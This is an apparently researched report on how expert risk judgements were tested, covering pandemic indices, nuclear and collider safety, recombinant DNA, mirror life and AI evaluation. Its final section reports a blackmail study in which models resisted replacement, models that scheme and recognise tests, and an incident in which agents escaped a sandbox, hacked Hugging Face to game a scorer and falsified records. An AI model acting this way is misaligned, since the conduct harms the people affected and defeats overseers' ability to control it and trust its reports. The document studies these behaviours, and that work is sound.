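Expert judgements about preparedness had seldom been tested so soon, and they did poorly in early comparisons with death counts. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares countries' scores on the index with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020, and finds a correlation of only 0.31. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, an assessment of preparedness that WHO supports. The two sets of scores were much more closely correlated with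 each other, at 0.82. In Goldman's terms, this agreement was weak evidence if both groups of assessors had relied on the same assumptions.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. At first, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

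Two other problems distorted the early comparisons. A country that tests few people and keeps poor records will undercount its deaths from COVID-19. The disease is also far more dangerous to old people, who make up a larger share of the population in the rich countries that tend to score well. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that misclassified deaths, older populations and an earlier start to the epidemic explained most of the puzzle.

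*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* includes a comparison that shows the effect of each correction. The calculation holds pre-pandemic national income constant and covers the first 300 days after each country's first case.

| Deaths counted | Change in death rate for each 10% rise in the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
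| Corrected for incomplete data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for incomplete data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The result in the last row is in the direction the experts had predicted, but only just distinguishable from no effect at all.

The best-known correction, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), used age-adjusted excess mortality, or deaths above the number expected in normal times. Its data covered 183 countries, according to the New Zealand-based Public Health Communication Centre. The GHS Index website says that the vast majority of countries that entered the pandemic with strong capacities had lower death rates than less prepared ones.

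Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they were assessing their own organisation's work. Their corrections could still be right, since anyone comparing countries should allow for age and missing records, and Goldschmidt and Markovic's group had already reached similar conclusions. A more serious weakness is that analysts settled on these corrections after the simple comparison had failed. As with the Kuwait oil fires, it would have been better if the experts had said in advance what result would count against them.

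An index that is right on average can still mislead a government about whether its own country is ready. The Public Health Communication Centre reports that the index predicted outcomes for countries with land borders but not for islands, and suggests that measures of preparedness should give more weight to border controls. The country ranked first in 2019 later lost more than a million people to COVID-19.

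### The wrong disease

In *Module 1 Report*, from Britain's public inquiry, Hallett (2024) found that the country, which had ranked second for pandemic preparedness, had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza, and ministers had received too narrow a range of expert advice. The government's 2011 strategy focused much more on coping with the effects of an influenza pandemic than on stopping one. That may be sensible for influenza, which spreads quickly and for which manufacturers already know how to make vaccines. But the strategy left Britain with little idea of how to trace contacts or quarantine people on a large scale, or of what a lockdown would do.

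According to the report, as quoted in Civil Service World, either nobody had thought about the problems the planners missed, or nobody had been able to get enough people to act on them. The inquiry called this groupthink, which it said affected "officials, experts and ministers alike", but it mostly blamed the leaders of the organisations responsible for preparedness.

Neustadt and Fineberg had used the same word in 1978, when they warned that panel members drawn from the small circle of influenza specialists would tend to agree with one another and oversell their conclusions. They advised health secretaries to have competent scientists from outside that circle check the reasoning. Such a scientist might well have asked the British planners why they assumed the next pandemic would be influenza, since SARS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, had spread to several continents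 in 2003.

Experts were therefore right that a pandemic would come and often wrong about how to prepare for it. A sound warning needed little more than the base rate of past pandemics, and specialists in rival schools could all agree on it. To choose a plan, they had to guess which pathogen would emerge, how it would spread, and how people and institutions would behave. A government that trusted them on the plan because they were right about the warning was giving them authority they had not earned. It is also a mistake to conclude from the failures of 2020 that experts know nothing about pandemics, since they correctly warned that one would come.

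### What sustained the field between pandemics

Pandemics come decades apart, so experts can't learn much from them alone. Ordinary infectious disease gives experts the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought essential for good judgement. Every year the CDC's advisers recommend which influenza strains to vaccinate against and who should have the vaccine, and the following winter they find out how well they chose. Local outbreaks test laboratories and doctors in the same way. The Public Health Communication Centre had tested the 2019 index against ordinary infectious disease. For each ten-point rise in the score, the share of deaths due to such diseases was 4.8% lower. That result gave people some reason to trust the index before COVID-19, though not for a new kind of disease.

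Surveillance produces results that outsiders can check. In 1976 the CDC built the best system the country had ever had for tracking influenza and the effects of the vaccine, and within eleven weeks it had helped to reveal a side effect too rare for the vaccine trials to find. The experts deserve credit for monitoring that stopped their own programme, although it did little for their reputation at the time.

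Permanent agencies keep laboratories and trained staff working between pandemics, but they also have their own interests. In 1976 the budget office suspected that the CDC had exaggerated the threat to get money. The suspicion was natural, but several of the CDC's staff expected the programme to bring them only trouble. People would blame them for deaths if they did too little and for waste if no pandemic came.

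Officials also rehearse for pandemics. An exercise can show whether hospitals have enough beds for the imagined patients or whether ministries know who is in charge, but the people who design it choose the disease. In 2016, Britain's Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic, the kind the country already expected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a nationwide exercise at least every three years and a single independent body, established by law, to take responsibility for preparedness. The exercises would help more if people outside the influenza field wrote some of the scenarios.

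This practice may also have contributed to the mistake. It is natural for specialists who deal with influenza every winter to picture the next pandemic as a worse version of the influenza they know. Still, they had far more to practise on than researchers who study loss of control over AI.

### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on how to prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. No country can sign it yet, because the member states left the hardest part, sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, for an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian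 outlet hostile to WHO, reports that the agreement already has a target for emergencies. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production as they made it, at least half of that as a donation.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the main dispute is over whether users can access genetic sequences anonymously. Richer countries want this, but poorer ones fear that they would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting any vaccine. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though the negotiators reported significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they planned three more rounds before the new deadline of May 2027.

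This delay reflects little on the experts. The negotiators disagree about who should get the vaccines and who should pay, which epidemiologists cannot settle, and not about whether another pandemic will come.

The American position challenges expert authority more. The United States withdrew from WHO on 22 January 2026 and has rejected the 2024 amendments to the international health regulations. According to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, justified the withdrawal by saying that WHO had ignored a warning from Taiwan about the outbreak in Wuhan at the end of 2019. That is a complaint about WHO's track record, though the government may have had other motives. WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and lost about a quarter of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. The United States also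 blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness in the autumn, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026). The CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, objected to "divisive ideologies" in the declaration and cited the unfinished dispute over pathogens and drug patents.

Measles is a useful comparison because almost everything about it can be verified. Two doses of vaccine give 97% protection, and outbreaks stop when about 95% of people have had them. Anyone can check these figures against decades of case counts. Measles experts have about as good a track record as any in medicine, yet that has not stopped American vaccination rates from falling under a health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has for years cast doubt on the vaccine without scientific evidence. By mid-November the CDC had counted 5,182 confirmed cases in 2026,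 more than twice the total for 2025. The Korea Times' *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's branch in the Americas, had withdrawn the country's measles-elimination status after 26 years.

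## How were experts judged when the dangerous thing had not been built?

Asteroids, warheads and influenza viruses existed when experts warned about them, but scientists have also had to judge the dangers of things nobody had made yet, such as an explosion hot enough to set fire to the air or a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. Instead of observing them, scientists used a limit calculated from established theory, a natural event that resembled the feared one, or small, contained experiments.

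### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some of the physicists developing the atomic bomb wondered whether it might burn up the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb heated the surrounding air enough to start fusion, and that fusion heated the next layer enough to do the same, the reaction might spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

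Three Los Alamos physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, wrote up the reassuring calculation in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose. Hot electrons radiate when they pass close to nuclei, and because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes without heating anything nearby. The reaction can spread only if

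energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation,

and they found that the losses were always greater.

The three physicists made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that each reaction released a great deal of energy. Under these assumptions, energy losses still exceeded gains, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of only about two. Reaching such temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any then under consideration.

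A calculation like this can replace observation if scientists have tested the theory well under similar conditions, the margin is larger than any likely error, and the calculation includes every process that matters. Physicists understood the radiation well. But the three men admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility, and they called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Weinberg had the same doubt about calculations of reactor accidents.

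Most of the people who accepted the argument were building the bomb. The work was secret, so independent scientists could not check it before the first test in July 1945. In October, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, saw a much larger flash than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

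In early 1946, before a test that would explode an atomic bomb under water, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, again raised the question of whether a bomb could make air or water explode. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument was flimsy. That March, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, published an explanation of why neither air nor water would explode.

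In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a fuller analysis in a physics journal. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it actually contains. These figures are more persuasive than a bare assurance because other physicists can see how far real conditions are from dangerous ones. Both men worked at a weapons laboratory, and Wood, a protégé of Teller, made claims about small asteroids that astronomers later rejected. But once the analysis was published, anyone with the training could check it. The bomb's designers had deserved their authority on this question in 1945, but outsiders could not have known that at the time.

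### Particle colliders

Physicists also used evidence from nature to answer fears about colliders, machines that smash particles together at very high speed. In 1999 some people worried that RHIC, a new collider on Long Island, might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop colliders in court, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but that questions in the media multiplied anyway. The laboratory's reviewers pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

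CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a similar review for its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared the LHC's collisions with those that cosmic rays cause on Earth. To match an LHC collision, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts. Rays at least that energetic strike each square centimetre of the Earth at a rate of 5 × 10^−14 per second. The Earth's surface area is about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, so some 250,000 arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10^22 have arrived in 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two main detectors each expected about 10^17 collisions over their planned lifetimes, so cosmic rays have already produced roughly 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth at these energies or higher.

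This does not settle the matter, because the two kinds of collision produce particles that move at different speeds. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a heavy new particle may be almost at rest and could stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, and whatever it creates flies onwards at nearly the speed of light. A microscopic black hole with no electric charge might therefore pass harmlessly through the Earth if a cosmic ray created it, but stay and grow if the LHC did. Reviewers of RHIC had tried to deal with the difference in speed by considering strangelets that form in open space, slow down and end up in new stars. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) reports that this argument, which was pivotal to the RHIC assessment, was demonstrably flawed.

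The strongest reason not to fear microscopic black holes is that they should emit Hawking radiation and vanish almost as soon as they form. Nearly all physicists accept this, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed Hawking radiation directly. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore assumed that the black holes would last and examined what would happen to the Earth.

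They replaced the Earth with white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short range. How fast a black hole would grow depends mainly on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. Giddings and Mangano divided the possibilities in two:

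- If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The ranges overlap, so every distance falls into at least one. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, which makes the conclusion more secure.

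A natural experiment works only if nature has done much the same thing many times, in places where people would see the damage. Experts must also show that any differences between the natural and artificial versions don't matter, which took most of the work here. The Earth's survival has another weakness as evidence, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. The survival of white dwarfs avoids this problem because people could have lived through the loss of distant stars and noticed that old ones were missing.

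The argument also does not cover every future machine. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) reworked it for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. Cosmic rays powerful enough for that comparison are much rarer.

Four of the five people who wrote the CERN review worked at CERN, including Mangano. An outsider had good reason to suspect bias, but this mattered less than at Los Alamos because the arguments were public before the machine started. Astronomers with no stake in the collider had also measured the ages of the white dwarfs. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but in some of the scenarios a black hole would take billions of years to grow, so the evidence from the stars is still the better reason for confidence.

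### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They worried that they might make a harmless microbe dangerous by giving it genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces much of the alarm to experiments that two graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, some of which they never carried out.

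Berg then chaired a committee that publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they had tried to evaluate the hazards. Its eleven members signed the request, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in July 1974. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique. Berg and Singer say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many disliked it.

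About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present, to decide whether to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. They had hardly any data on the risks. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in their summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that estimates of the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Kahneman and Klein would have given such intuitions little weight, since nobody had any experience to base them on. But the scientists proposed to match the precautions to the estimated risk and to change both as they learned more, so nobody would have to rely on the first estimates for long.

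| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
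| High | Extending antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

Biologists ranked mammalian DNA as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. As a second barrier in case the walls and air locks failed, they would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and carriers for the new genes that could grow only in those bacteria. They had to test these safeguards before relying on them. Some experiments, such as copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens, had to wait.

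The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the agency relaxed them. By 1978 the rules seemed stricter than necessary, and the NIH added a procedure for revising them in public. It also appointed 14 new members to its advisory committee, including six who were not biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for some work with E. coli K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of the experiments, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

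Some outsiders wanted much more control. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that something like Frankenstein might crawl out of a laboratory. At the city council's request, Harvard and MIT paused some experiments while eight citizens reviewed the question. The council then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. In Congress, the proposals of 1977 and 1978 ranged from licences to a total moratorium, but neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on any of them.

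Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer wrote that biologists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most such work was no longer regulated. By the 3/n rule, even one million harmless experiments would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at about three per million. That limit applies to the kinds of experiment biologists did, many of which used weakened bacteria, and not to the kinds they avoided. Biologists also discovered that genes move between species in nature, which provided a long-running natural experiment.

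Recombinant DNA research proved much less dangerous than scientists' warning had suggested, yet the scientists kept most of their authority. Unlike the 1976 swine flu programme, the DNA guidelines were designed to change with the evidence, and they mainly inconvenienced the people who had proposed them.

Working in stages helps only if the danger appears while people can still contain it, and if they can learn about riskier versions from results with safer ones. Someone must also be able to enforce a pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its money.

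### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has built a mirror organism.

In December 2024 a group of scientists published an article in *Science* warning that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they also published a 299-page technical analysis and thought the capability was at least a decade away. The immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they argued that it might not detect a mirror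 bacterium until the infection was severe. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the group argued that a sufficiently robust one might still spread among people, animals and plants.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Mirror-image drugs look promising partly because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. But bacteria, unlike drug molecules, feed, grow and produce waste. Konopinski and his colleagues could use physics to calculate a limit on the danger they were studying. Immunology provides a plausible explanation of how mirror bacteria could cause harm, but no comparable calculation of how likely that is.

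British scientific advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to a Russian-language news report of 2026, *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). Researchers also disagree about how much work to stop. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a commentary in *Nature* by the biologist Ting Zhu on whether even research on mirror-image molecules should end, and a news story in the same journal about the growing debate. A ban on all such molecules would deprive medicine of some benefits, while a ban on complete organisms might come too late if scientists had already made most of the parts.

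Nobody has found mirror organisms in nature, so researchers cannot study their effects there. Experiments done in stages can answer some questions, such as how immune cells respond to mirror-image fragments that cannot reproduce. The last stage, making an organism that can reproduce, is much riskier because people might be unable to bring it under control if it escaped. Biologists could learn from their first recombinant bacteria because those bacteria were weak and had natural enemies. A laboratory could try to weaken a mirror bacterium too, but it would have to rely on its containment before it knew what the organism could do.

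One strong point in the warning's favour is that several of its authors argued against their apparent interest. They had hoped to create mirror organisms, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that some had worked towards it before deciding against it. Berg's committee had likewise asked its members' own laboratories to wait. At Los Alamos and CERN, most of the experts who declared the project safe wanted it to go ahead. An outsider would expect them to call it safe whether or not it was, and so would learn more from their arguments than from their verdict.

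But a warning from the people who would build a thing can also serve their interests. Berg and Singer wrote that one benefit of the scientists' caution was avoiding restrictive national laws. The scientists who wrote the mirror life warning now organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on mirror life. The Academies' proceedings of that workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), are therefore not an entirely independent sign of concern, although requesting a workshop does not determine what its participants conclude.

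Official bodies have taken the warning seriously but have adopted few binding measures. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises American lawmakers, reported that mirror life was not yet technically feasible. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and regulating key technologies later. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties at the same time, because these take so long. They thought medical countermeasures could be only a limited fallback.

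According to the Russian-language report, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss what to do. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that US government documents now mention mirror organisms, though this does not amount to a ban.

Governments give up little by agreeing with the warning about mirror bacteria. The scientists who issued it do not believe that anyone is trying to make the bacteria now, and NTI's *Risky Business* cites the lack of practical benefit as a reason to act early. The experts' influence so far is therefore weak evidence that governments would listen if a valuable industry already depended on the research. A successful ban would also leave the warning's central claim untested. Biologists learned that their fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated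 because they continued the experiments, whereas the scientists warning about mirror life are asking everyone not to do the decisive experiment.

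## What can existing AI systems show about systems not yet built?

AI researchers have many existing systems to study, whereas biologists have no mirror bacterium. One premise of the argument for a permanent limit on expert authority is that evidence from existing systems cannot replace a check on the feared event itself. For loss of control, that evidence comes from capability trends, constructed scenarios, tests before release and real incidents. In each case experts have to draw conclusions about unbuilt systems from those already observed, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

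### Capability trends

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision, and a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length is therefore a measure of difficulty. Agents usually work several times faster than people.

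*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The researchers timed experts on tasks that took between one second and 16 hours, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's "time horizon" and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds one time in five at tasks four times as long as its horizon.

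OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 on this larger set, though most of the new estimates stayed within the old margins of error.

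On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR cannot tell from these tests whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would fix this, but somebody has to time people doing them. Even one attempt at each of a hundred month-long tasks would take more than eight years of skilled work.

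Tasks ten times as long as 16 hours would take a person about a month. To reach them, the horizon has to double 3.3 times, which takes about ten months at the 89-day rate and nearly two years at the seven-month rate. That range is wide for anyone planning a law, but extending the trend this far is fairly sound. The trend has continued through several generations of models, even though, as Bengio and colleagues report, the gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

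The inference to other kinds of work is weaker because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other domains, including self-driving and ordinary computer use, with less robust data. Growth was similarly exponential, but the horizons differed widely in length. Most jobs are also messier than the tests, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

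The weakest inference is from long software tasks to loss of control. Nobody knows what length of task a system would have to complete before it could escape human control, or whether task length is the right measure. A time horizon also measures only what a model can do. A model could have a horizon of a year but no tendency or opportunity to use its abilities harmfully.

### Constructed scenarios

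Researchers study tendencies by inventing situations in which a model could gain by misbehaving. The best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

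Critics objected that the scenario was unlike a real office. It put a threat and a weapon side by side, as a thriller would, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may have just continued the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues made a broader complaint about research on AI scheming, comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects.

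Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options, had placed the important facts unusually close together, and knew of no such behaviour in real use. But they added that the models had often written in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead, and that companies were giving models more autonomy and more access to private information. To check whether the models were only acting out what they took to be a test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those in which it called it a test.

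That result is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing a role, but it is not conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reliably indicate what causes its behaviour.

A later experiment supports part of the critics' case. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) ran the blackmail scenario 66,600 times across ten models. Without any precautions, the models resorted to blackmail in 39% of runs on average. When they could instead refer the matter to an independent reviewer who was certain to pause the decision, the rate fell to 1.2%. Much of the original behaviour therefore depended on the lack of a decent alternative, although the models still sometimes chose blackmail when a harmless option was available.

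Anthropic's newer models also improved. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), its published report on the model's safety, Anthropic said that the model almost never misbehaved in scenarios like these. The researchers also found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and that this probably explained some of the improvement.

Lynch and colleagues tested models under strong temptation, much as the biologists in Weinberg's example gave mice a high radiation dose of 30 roentgens. The results show that models of 2025 could choose blackmail without anyone telling them to, which some people had doubted. They are very weak evidence of how often a model would do it in an ordinary office. They are even weaker evidence about future models, because training can change the behaviour within months, as it apparently did at Anthropic.

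### What model evaluations can rule out

Model evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually run before its release. They are most useful when a model fails. If capable testers try hard to get a model to complete a necessary step of an attack, with good tools and many attempts, and it never comes close, that model is very unlikely to carry out the attack on its own. This conclusion applies only to that model with those tools, so testers have to repeat the work for each new model.

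Evaluations become less useful once models start to pass them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Their tests had removed a reason for confidence in the models' safety, but had not shown whether, or how much, the models would help in practice. Answering questions about a pathogen is only part of what a novice would need to do.

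Tests of tendencies can also miss rare behaviour, which matters when many copies of a model run at once. If 1,000 test runs produce no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, about 90 of 30,000 deployed agents would misbehave, even if they were no more likely to do so than in the test.

AI systems may not behave as they did in testing. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to read and reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that the user needs. They then tested the models in more than 180 settings unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's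 o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The researchers also found that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, and that this recognition made them behave better. Some of the apparent thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and nobody yet knows how much. Bengio and colleagues describe the same rise in test recognition across the industry and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

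Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. If a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time, a pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the dangerous model recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A failure remains strong evidence of danger in both cases. Evaluations can therefore support an expert's warning about a particular model better than they can support an assurance that it is safe, and the gap will widen if models get better at recognising tests.

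### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a real incident provided evidence that no one had planned to collect. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. Instead, many communicated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

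Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

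The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of their tasks seem to have been impossible, though the makers of the test had not intended this. OpenAI reports in its technical account that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents soon had a way to produce the right answers, but in their reasoning they treated those answers as worthless because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up this check, but the agents were trying to get around it, and most attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

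Before the incident, several expert claims about advanced AI rested mostly on arguments and small experiments. Some of what the experts had claimed was then observed in the incident.

| Earlier claim | What the investigators found | What they did not find, or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will seek a high score by means their developers did not intend | Hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to cheat the scorer | Whether training can reliably remove the habit |
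| Systems with different goals will seek the same means | Agents with different tasks collected passwords and access to computers | Agents seeking power over people for its own sake |
| Separate systems may cooperate against their developer's rules | Agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and took risks for one another | Cooperation between models from rival companies |
| Systems may falsify evidence of what they have done | About 7% of the agents' records contained false entries, all of them apparently small trials | A sustained effort to deceive human investigators |
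| Systems may escape human control permanently | Nothing of the kind | Whether more capable systems could do it |

The claim in the second row is instrumental convergence. The incident is a real but narrow example of it, because the agents had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle.

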